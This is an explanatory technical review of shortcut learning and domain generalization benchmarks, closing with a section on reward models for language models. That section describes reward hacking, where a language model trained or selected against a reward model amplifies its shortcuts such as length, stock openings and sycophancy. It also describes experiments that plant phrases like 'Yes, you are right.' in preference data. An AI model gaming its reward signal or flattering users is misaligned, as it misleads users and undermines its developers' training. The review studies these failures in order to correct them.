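Even then, a better pretrained network or more varied training data is worth trying before an invariance penalty or feature recombination. Erasing the shortcut makes sense only if its link with the label will change when the model is used and the shortcut is easy to recognise in the input. An erasure method is worth testing on a classifier that already ignores the shortcut before relying on it. If the method makes that classifier less accurate or more dependent on the shortcut, it is removing the wrong features.

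## Testing whether a claimed gain is real

ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 46.9% in the final-layer experiments but 79.7% in the study of balancing, so a new method that reached 75% would look much better than the first baseline and worse than the second. Before crediting a method with a gain, it is therefore worth checking how well the experimenters tuned the baseline and whether relying on the shortcut lowered accuracy on their test.

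### Tuning every method equally

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for making predictions in unseen environments, called *domains*, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under identical conditions, including ERM, IRM and GroupDRO. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

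"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" trained networks on all but one of a dataset's environments, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each environment. Every method got 20 random draws of its hyperparameters. The whole study was run three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 networks in total.

No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed for four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% to 84.5%). They suspect that ERM did better because of a larger network, more image augmentation and careful tuning, and note that these might improve other methods too. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

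### Choosing the final model

Twenty settings produce twenty networks, and someone has to pick one. This is easy when the validation data resemble the data the model will meet in use. When they don't, any rule for picking a network relies on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- **Training-environment validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
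- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains with each training environment left out in turn, measures accuracy on the one left out, and picks the settings with the best average. It then retrains on all the training environments.
- **Oracle selection** picks the network with the highest accuracy on validation data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, because it uses data that would not be available in practice.

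| Selection rule | Coloured MNIST, ERM | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Average of seven datasets, ERM | Average of seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one environment out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Coloured MNIST figures are averages over three test environments, and a network that used only shape would score about 75% in each. IRM came close to 75% only with the oracle selection rule. Changing the selection rule moved ERM's accuracy by 24 points, about twice the largest gap between ERM and IRM under any one rule.

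The reason is clearest when the test environment is the one where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. On validation data from the other two environments, a network that uses colour is right 85% of the time, and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time. Selecting by training-environment validation accuracy therefore picks the colour network even if one of the 20 settings produced the shape network. With IRM, this selection method tends to favour a penalty too weak to have any effect. Validating on a held-out training environment doesn't help, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments.

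With the oracle, IRM's average over the seven datasets was 0.3 points higher than ERM's, but this lead came entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. Even with a fixed rule for choosing them, information about the test data can leak in. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the problem doesn't address pretrained weights. A network pretrained on a large collection of web images, for instance, may already have been trained on many sketches, in which case sketches are not an unseen test environment.

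### IRM on natural shifts

DomainBed includes artificial datasets, and its natural ones have few environments. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, camera traps or users. They chose settings using a validation set from environments in neither the training nor the test data. For wildlife pictures, for example, the training, validation and test sets came from different cameras. Researchers can then select for performance in new environments without using the test environment, but they need additional environments to do so.

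IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets on which they ran it. The table gives six of the nine.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera traps | F1 averaged over species | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Accuracy | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 30.0% |
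| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 66.3% |

The difference on the tumour data is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, but the large losses on the camera traps and cell images exceed the variation between runs. IRM's one success, on CivilComments, isn't evidence that its penalty helps, because Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to their implementation, which sampled the rare groups more often.

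A model's accuracy can drop on new data because of the shift or because the new data is harder. In one WILDS task, models trained on photographs of European fields have to find wheat heads in test photographs that include North American fields. Wheat heads are harder to detect where they grow close together. To check whether difficulty explained the drop, Koh and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of both kinds of image and tested it on the same kind of test data. It scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model that had not seen the test environments, so the shift did cause a loss. This comparison doesn't show that the loss came from a shortcut, since unfamiliar wheat varieties could have the same effect.

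### Causal features in tables of data

When each input is a named column in a table, an analyst can use causal knowledge directly by keeping only the causes of the label. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The broader "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affect the label, even if the label might also affect them. In the diabetes prediction task, education and former smoking were classed as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

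In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both in familiar domains and in new ones, within the margin of error. Other results pointed the same way:

- Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such features.
- IRM, REx and three related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, in the eight tasks with enough domains to run them.
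- Among 500 random subsets of features per task, almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in a task about whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested helped. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

The sets of causal features were often very small. To predict deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt kept five of 7,491 features. In seven tasks, the models trained on causal features often did little more than predict the most common label. The study therefore compares all available features with those that experts can confidently call causal, a set that may omit many of the true causes.

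Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that several of the "causal" features were unstable. They examined Nastl and Hardt's own measurements for three of the tasks with the largest gaps. In the income task, the relationship between place of birth or race and income varied considerably between domains, although Nastl and Hardt had classed both features as causal. Many non-causal features had stable relationships with the label. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal classifications were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. A true cause can also look unstable when examined alone if the label's other causes differ between domains.

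They also simulated a case where the causal feature wins:

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r contains the other features, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features did better than the model with x alone when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but worse when s changed to −1.

A simple version shows how large the change must be. Let r be a single feature, let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model with both features then has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with x alone has 1 + s². At s = 1 the errors are 1 and 2, and at s = −1 they are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = 0.5, so the link between r and y must lose more than half its strength before dropping r lowers the error. Since the equation generates y partly from r, the simulation models a relationship that reverses, whether or not we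 call it causal.

Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict causal theory, but suggest that ordinary tabular data rarely meet its assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions failed. Nobody has identified the complete set of true causes, so neither side shows how it would have performed. In practice, the sensible default for tabular data is to keep every feature that will be available at prediction time, unless there is a specific reason to expect its link with the label to change.

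### Newer results on hidden confounding

Hidden confounders may explain why additional features help. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) considers an unrecorded confounder whose distribution differs between environments. A feature that neither causes the label nor results from it can still carry information about this confounder, so including the feature partly adjusts for it. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rose with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed it falling. IRM, REx and GroupDRO gave similar results. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, recovered the correct direction.

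Slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, compare the methods on Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. The table shows accuracy in new environments. XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
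| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

All five methods performed better with all the features than with the causal ones alone, but three performed slightly better still with the arguably causal set. IRM and REx performed much worse than the others with every feature set.

A small drop in accuracy on new data is a poor measure of success, because a model that always predicts the same label may show no drop. In another comparison in the slides, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 83.7% on familiar data to 80.9% on new data, while IRM's fell from 67.7% to 65.5%. IRM had the slightly smaller drop but was still 15 points less accurate on the new data.

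### Tests that do not penalise shortcuts

ERM's good results could also mean that the tests were unsuitable. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line* because the models fall close to a line when you plot one accuracy against the other. If the new data penalised shortcuts, models that relied on them would gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on new data, which would break the pattern.

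*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the main requirement in words: in the test data, the correlation between shortcut and label must reverse, or the shortcut's signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

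In the digits example, weakening the correlation between colour and label may not be enough to expose a network that relies on colour. Suppose shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, and colour matches it 90% of the time in training. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in a new environment, a network that follows colour will be 80% accurate there and still beat a network that uses shape. The shape network will be more accurate only if colour matches less than 75% of the time. At 60%, the colour network already does worse, even though the correlation has not reversed.

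Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. The audit covered datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). *OoD-Bench* (2022) had already distinguished two kinds of shift. PACS mainly tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of input, such as sketches, while Coloured MNIST tests what happens when a correlation changes.

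ERM's success on most of DomainBed is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts, but the specialised methods wouldn't necessarily win on better tests. Coloured MNIST penalises the shortcut, yet IRM clearly beat ERM on it only with oracle selection. Testing only on datasets where shortcuts reverse would also exaggerate how often reversals happen in practice. Such datasets measure how a model copes with a reversal, not its expected accuracy in an ordinary new environment.

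### Failures hidden by the average

A test set that shows accuracy on the line can still contain many examples where a shortcut does harm. Suppose a shortcut holds in 70% of new images. One model is 80% accurate whether or not the shortcut holds. Another relies on the shortcut and is 95% accurate where it holds and 55% where it doesn't. The second model has the higher average accuracy, 83%, although it is 25 points worse on the 30% of images where the shortcut fails.

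Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples without labels for the shortcut:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data of the same kind.
2. Record which examples from the new environment each model classifies correctly.
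3. Give every new example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between the models' familiar accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, with a penalty that controls how many examples are selected.
4. Measure the correlation again using models that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3, their threshold for a clear negative relationship.

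| Dataset | New examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the new scans and −0.60 on the selected 55,000. It stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation. The conclusions also held when the models used for selection and for checking had different architectures, although the strength of the correlation changed.

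This is good evidence that averages can hide systematic failures, but it doesn't identify their cause. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of all the new scans. For most other datasets, there was little information to help interpret the subsets. The failures could also have a cause other than a shortcut. For example, if the new hospital labelled borderline scans differently, the models that had best learned the training hospitals' convention would do worst on those scans.

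OODSelect required up to 4,200 models per dataset, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released the subsets for others to use. When researchers already know which shortcut to look for, testing for it directly takes much less computation.

### Decisions to make before training

An analyst should write down the rule for choosing the final model before seeing any test results. If the shortcut is labelled, the rule can be to choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Without such labels, an additional environment can be used for validation, as in WILDS. If neither is available, the analyst has to select on the training environments, which may well favour a model that relies on the shortcut. Fixing the rule in advance keeps the analyst from wrongly concluding that a method works on unknown shifts when its settings were chosen using test data, as they were in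 the experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues. Results from selection on test data (oracle selection) can still be informative, but they should be reported in a separate column.

The ERM baseline should have the same pretrained network, image augmentation, number of trials and access to shortcut labels as the new method. Otherwise, a gain from tuning can easily be mistaken for a gain from the method. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 runs will be about 3.7 points above the average run, so comparing it with a single ERM run produces a false gain. Repeating the entire search, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, shows how much of a difference is due to chance.

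If the new method samples rare groups more often, ERM should do so too. On CivilComments, this comparison would have shown that IRM's gain came from the sampling rather than its penalty. The comparison should also include ERM with a refitted final layer, which takes little compute.

### Weakening and reversing the shortcut

The next step is to build a test set in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Accuracy at a new site does not show that a model ignores the shortcut, because the shortcut may still hold there. The test set can use existing counterexamples, such as cows on sand, or edited inputs, such as images in which one hospital's token is replaced with another's. Existing counterexamples may differ in other ways, and edited inputs may contain visible traces of the editing, so agreement between results on the two is more convincing than either result alone.

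With more than two classes, each test example can be given the shortcut value of another class. Kaur and colleagues did this in a simulation with five classes. In the two training environments, the shortcut matched the label in 90% and 100% of examples. In the test environment, it always took the value of a neighbouring class.

Testing whether a method can handle an unseen reversal requires training data that doesn't contain one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows how much this matters on Coloured MNIST. Adding a training environment in which colour favoured the usual class left accuracy in the reversed environment far below the typical level. When the added environment had colour reversed, the standard deviation across environments fell to single digits, even for baseline methods.

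Researchers should report accuracy separately for each combination of label and shortcut. Koh and colleagues' ERM model for CivilComments had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%, so the average alone would have hidden how poorly it performed on that group.

Worst-group accuracy is often a noisy estimate because the worst group tends to be small. With 50 examples and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way, so a five-point gain could easily be due to chance. Taking the minimum over many groups also tends to make the worst group look worse than it is. If a model is 80% accurate on each of 16 groups with 100 test examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 73%.

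Testing a correction at several shortcut strengths shows when it is worthwhile. In an invented example, the classes are balanced and a token matches the diagnosis in 90% of training scans. The ordinary model is 97% accurate when the token matches and 40% when it doesn't. The corrected model scores 88% and 76%. A third model, which has learned to treat the token as evidence against the diagnosis it usually accompanies, scores 60% and 90%. If only the share of matching scans changes, each model's overall accuracy is the average of its two scores, weighted by the shares of matching and non-matching scans.

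| Scans where the token matches | Ordinary model | Corrected model | Overcorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.3% | 86.8% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 79.9% | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| 30% | 57.1% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 77.2% | 87.0% |

The correction improves accuracy only if the token matches in fewer than 80% of scans. Testing only at a 10% match rate would have made the overcorrected model look better, although it still depends on the token, but in the opposite direction. This happened in practice with the largest IRM penalty in the experiment with actors' names.

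Another useful test is to vary the shortcut's strength in the training data, including a version where the shortcut is unrelated to the label. A method that removes shortcuts should improve little on ERM in that version. If it still beats ERM by about as much as when the shortcut predicts the label, its gain probably comes from something else, such as additional layers. Sui and colleagues included this control in their graph experiments.

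### Checking predictions within each label

Accuracy can miss a dependence on the confounder that doesn't change the predicted class. Suppose a model gives sick patients an average disease probability of 0.85 at one hospital and 0.65 at another, with every score above 0.5. The model classifies all of them correctly, but if doctors treated only patients who scored above 0.7, they would treat many more at the first hospital.

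The last step therefore compares the predicted probabilities across values of the confounder, separately for each label:

1. Among test examples with the same label, calculate the difference in average predicted probability between the two hospitals.
2. Randomly reassign the hospital labels among those examples and calculate the difference again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. If fewer than 50 of these differences are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

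Holding the label fixed also avoids mistaking a difference in disease rates for reliance on a shortcut, since even a perfect classifier gives higher average scores at a hospital with more sick patients. In a causal task with a common cause, the comparison should instead include all examples, regardless of label.

A difference between hospitals is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a harmful shortcut. One hospital may treat more severe cases, which are easier to recognise. In the analysis by Reddy and colleagues, a representation that varies more between environments within each label can even predict better, because it carries information about a hidden confounder. With few examples, a test can find no significant difference even when the model depends heavily on the hospital, so the size of the difference and its confidence interval are more informative than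 its statistical significance.

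## Using these methods on reward models and language models

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

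Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. Best-of-N is a less expensive option that skips this training. It generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

### How a language model exploits a shortcut

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 80% of preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can be 80% accurate by counting words. In the paper's data of 700,000 pairs, the share was around 60%. Bold text, bullet points, emojis and stock openings can become shortcuts in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still favoured length, overconfidence and *sycophancy* (agreeing with the user whatever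 the facts). It also found biases related to answer order and towards the styles of particular language models.

Optimising a language model against a reward model makes the reward model's shortcuts more common in the output, whereas an ordinary classifier encounters a shortcut only as often as it occurs in the data. Suppose 5% of a language model's answers open with a stock phrase, and the reward model always scores answers with it higher. With best-of-8, which keeps the highest-scoring of eight answers, the phrase appears in 34% of the chosen answers. With best-of-64, it appears in 96%. Reinforcement learning can go further by training the language model to write the phrase every time. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

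Predicting preferences is a causal task, because people read the answers before they choose. Length could still correlate with preference for two reasons. Careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, which makes care a confounder. Or raters may like long answers, in which case length causes the recorded preference, and a correct causal estimate would include that effect. To remove it, developers would have to decide that the recorded preferences aren't quite what they want.

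### Averaging over a feature inside the reward model

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the adjustment formula to process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. A search procedure uses the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. In one example, the reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step stating that x was at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

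Their method, CRA, looks for the confounder among the reward model's own internal features:

1. Train a *sparse autoencoder* on each layer of the reward model. This network rewrites the layer's activations as a list of numbers eight times as long, most of them zero for any given word. Each number should correspond to a recognisable feature.
2. Label a step 1 if it is mathematically wrong but has a high score, and 0 otherwise.
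3. For each feature, divide the difference in average activation between the two groups by its standard error. Keep the features for which this t-statistic is above 4 or below −4.
4. Set the kept features to different values, compute the reward each time, and average the results.

The last step is the usual adjustment formula,

R(x) = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] P(Z = z)

where Y is the reward and Z the feature. In the derivation, Z is either present or absent, and Song and colleagues suggest giving each case a probability of 0.5. Suppose a step would score 0.9 with the feature and 0.5 without it. The adjusted score is then 0.7, whether or not the step actually has the feature.

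The equal prior assumes that half of all steps have the feature. If only 10% do, the adjusted score falls from 0.7 to 0.54, and if 90% do, it rises to 0.86. The search depends only on how steps rank, and the prior can change the ranking when the feature adds more to some steps' scores than to others. For example, a second step that scores 0.65 with the feature and 0.62 without it has an adjusted score of 0.635 under the equal prior, below the first step's 0.7. With a prior of 10%, it scores 0.623, above the first step's 0.54. The order switches when about 32% of steps have the feature. In their implementation, Song and colleagues avoid the equal-prior assumption by grouping the observed activations into bins and weighting each bin by its share of the steps.

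They tested CRA with two reward models and three language models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH dataset. Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, on average from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of wrong but highly scored steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps. Editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so passing the activations through the autoencoder doesn't explain the drop. But a reduction of 0.04 would leave the impossible step at about 0.93, so CRA can only change decisions between steps with similar scores.

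The search for the feature is the weakest part of the argument. It compares wrong, highly scored steps with all other steps, so it could select a feature that marks inequalities because mistakes are common there. Averaging over that feature would remove information the reward model needs. With enough labelled steps, even a trivial difference gives a t-statistic above 4. The feature is also computed from the step itself, so the data never contain the same step with two values of Z, a problem shared by confounder dictionaries. CRA avoids this problem by editing the network, but that measures how the reward model responds to the feature rather than how a correct judge would.

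Other methods change the reward model's final layer instead. *HARVE* (2026) finds the directions in the representation that distinguish good answers from matched answers that exploit the reward model, then removes the part of the final layer's weights that lies along those directions. It needs only a small set of these answer pairs and no retraining.

### Pairing a prompt with answers to other prompts

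Liu and colleagues use recombination to separate the quality of an answer from artefacts that don't depend on the prompt, such as length and format. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own preferred and rejected answers and four answers written for two other prompts. The six answers form 15 pairs, which they label by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the recorded preference stands.
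- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if it was the rejected answer.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

In an invented example, the shortcut is a stock phrase that appears independently in 60% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones. When only one answer in an original pair has the phrase, that answer wins 78% of the time. When one answer belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't, the phrase is equally common in winners and losers, so an answer that alone has the phrase wins 50% of the time. Across all 15 pairs, such an answer wins 52% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

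Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on these data no longer has a causal link from artefact to preference. This doesn't follow, because the answer with the phrase still wins 78% of the time when both answers are on topic. A flexible network could learn to pick the on-topic answer when there is only one and the answer with the phrase when both are on topic, as is usual when the reward model is in use. The method therefore relies on the network learning a simpler rule instead.

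Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and kept only the pairs on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This filtering probably helps, because the pairs it keeps are likely to include many in which an artefact caused the error. In the resulting 2.4 million examples, preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

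On RewardBench, a test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult conversations and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and code.

They also used the reward models to select a language model's answers or to train the language model. The next table shows how often the resulting answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval-2, where a language model is the judge. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to correct for the judge's own preference for long answers. ODIN is an earlier method that separates only length from quality.

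| Use of the reward model | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | Recombined data | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | Recombined data | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Training | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| Training | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
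| Training | Recombined data | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

Recombination raised the trained models' length-controlled rate by 19 points but their plain rate by only two, so most of the benefit seems to come from shorter answers of similar judged quality. ODIN got about three quarters of the length-controlled gain by correcting only for length. Removing the ties from the training data made little difference.

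Liu and colleagues tested other artefacts more directly by planting a shortcut. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then added it at random to new answers and applied best-of-N selection. The reward model trained on recombined data picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a separate project, also found this kind of augmentation effective.

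The method can't remove sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. An answer written for another prompt rarely agrees or disagrees with the user, so the new pairs contain no counterexamples. The method also always ranks a prompt's own answers above answers to other prompts, which can be wrong. If the rejected answer gives dangerous instructions, a polite refusal written for another prompt would be better. The higher safety score suggests that such cases did little harm overall.

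### Making the reward independent of the shortcut

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add the independence penalty of Veitch and colleagues to the reward model's loss. They sort answers into bins by the recorded shortcut, such as length, and penalise differences between the bins' distributions of rewards:

preference loss + λ Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′)

The sum covers all pairs of bins. One version applies the penalty to all answers together. The other applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers, which corresponds to the within-label condition.

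To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The overall penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the within-label penalty reduced it to 19.8%. This order matches the causal graph, because the researchers placed the phrase according to the label. The label therefore causes the shortcut, which makes the within-label condition the correct one.

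However, the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the experiment measures how often the model repeats a phrase and doesn't test whether it would agree with a mistake.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered three review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows the accuracy on reviews without the concept and the size of the bias that the concept causes, where 0 means no bias. Both are averaged over each dataset's three concepts.

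| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Within-label penalty | Overall penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, accuracy | 69.0% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Yelp, bias | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 74.4% | 60.6% | 87.9% |
| IMDB, bias | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Amazon, accuracy | 59.5% | 84.2% | 58.3% |
| Amazon, bias | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The within-label penalty reduced the bias most on all three datasets, as expected for a correlation that comes from selection. But it lowered accuracy on IMDB by 14 points, while the overall penalty raised it by 13. A developer who considered only bias would therefore have chosen the least accurate classifier for film reviews. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the two penalties affected accuracy so differently.

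They also trained reward models on conversations that mention demographic groups, and measured discrimination in decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant. The average discrimination score, where lower is better, was 0.171 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.121 after training with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the within-label penalty and 0.058 with the overall penalty. But when the questions named the group explicitly, training with the ordinary reward model raised the score from 0.007 to 0.018. The demographic terms filled 60 bins, so the penalty covered 1,770 pairs of bins.

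### Matching rewards across demographic details

Even an accurate reward model doesn't ensure that a language model treats two users alike. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. They labelled 1,737 pairs *invariant*, because both prompts call for the same answer, and 379 *dependent*, because the difference changes what a correct answer contains, for example in a health assessment. They labelled the remaining 466 *agnostic*, because it is reasonable either to give the same answer or to adapt it to the person.

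They trained a model of 4 billion parameters with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, 16 in this case, and standardises their rewards within the group, so it never compares the two prompts of a pair. Demir and colleagues added four objectives that do:

- *Response Matching* penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It also penalises harmless differences, such as pronouns.
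- *Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts, swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary, and averages the two rewards. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5.
- *Reward Expectation Matching* penalises ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average rewards under the two prompts.
- *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* takes the answers to one prompt, swaps the demographic words, and compares their average reward with that of the other prompt's answers. Both averages come from the same prompt, and the comparison is then repeated under the other one.

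The swap in the last objective matters because the reward model is biased. Demir and colleagues gave it identical answers under both prompts. It scored them 0.24 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white rather than a black person, and also 0.24 higher for a man than for a woman. If a language model gave the same answers to both prompts, Reward Expectation Matching would still measure a gap of 0.24, and training would push the model to change its answers to close it. The transformed version would measure no gap.

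GRPO standardises rewards within each prompt, which cancels any shift that applies to every answer to that prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, when they were paired with the prompt the language model had written them for. This bonus rewards tailoring the answer to the group, and GRPO doesn't remove it.

Standard reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. Of all the methods, it ended with the largest gap in yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. Three language models also judged the written answers for consistent advice, assumed ability and tone, and for unsolicited remarks about the group. Standard reinforcement learning scored lowest on all four criteria.

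Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the highest overall score from the judges, with about the same general reward as standard training. All four objectives slowed the growth of the differences, but none kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning. The judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair. Each judge also saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other person.

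Results also varied by benchmark, with Response Matching doing well on multiple-choice tests but poorly in written answers. The resulting model's advice on reaching a savings goal covered budgeting and investing for a white user, and added Black-led banks, churches and support groups for a Black user. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, even the model from standard training appeared less biased than the starting model, so a developer who used only BBQ would have missed the problem.

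### What makes reward models harder to correct

A hospital is a single confounder with a known list of values, but researchers don't agree on which shortcuts to remove from reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style features, including length and the number of paragraphs. *BiasReducer* (2026) works from a predefined list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy. *HARVE* tested eight reward models for 13 patterns of reward hacking, using 1,203 pairs of answers, and found severe failures on some patterns. A method that removes every shortcut on one of these lists may miss shortcuts on another.

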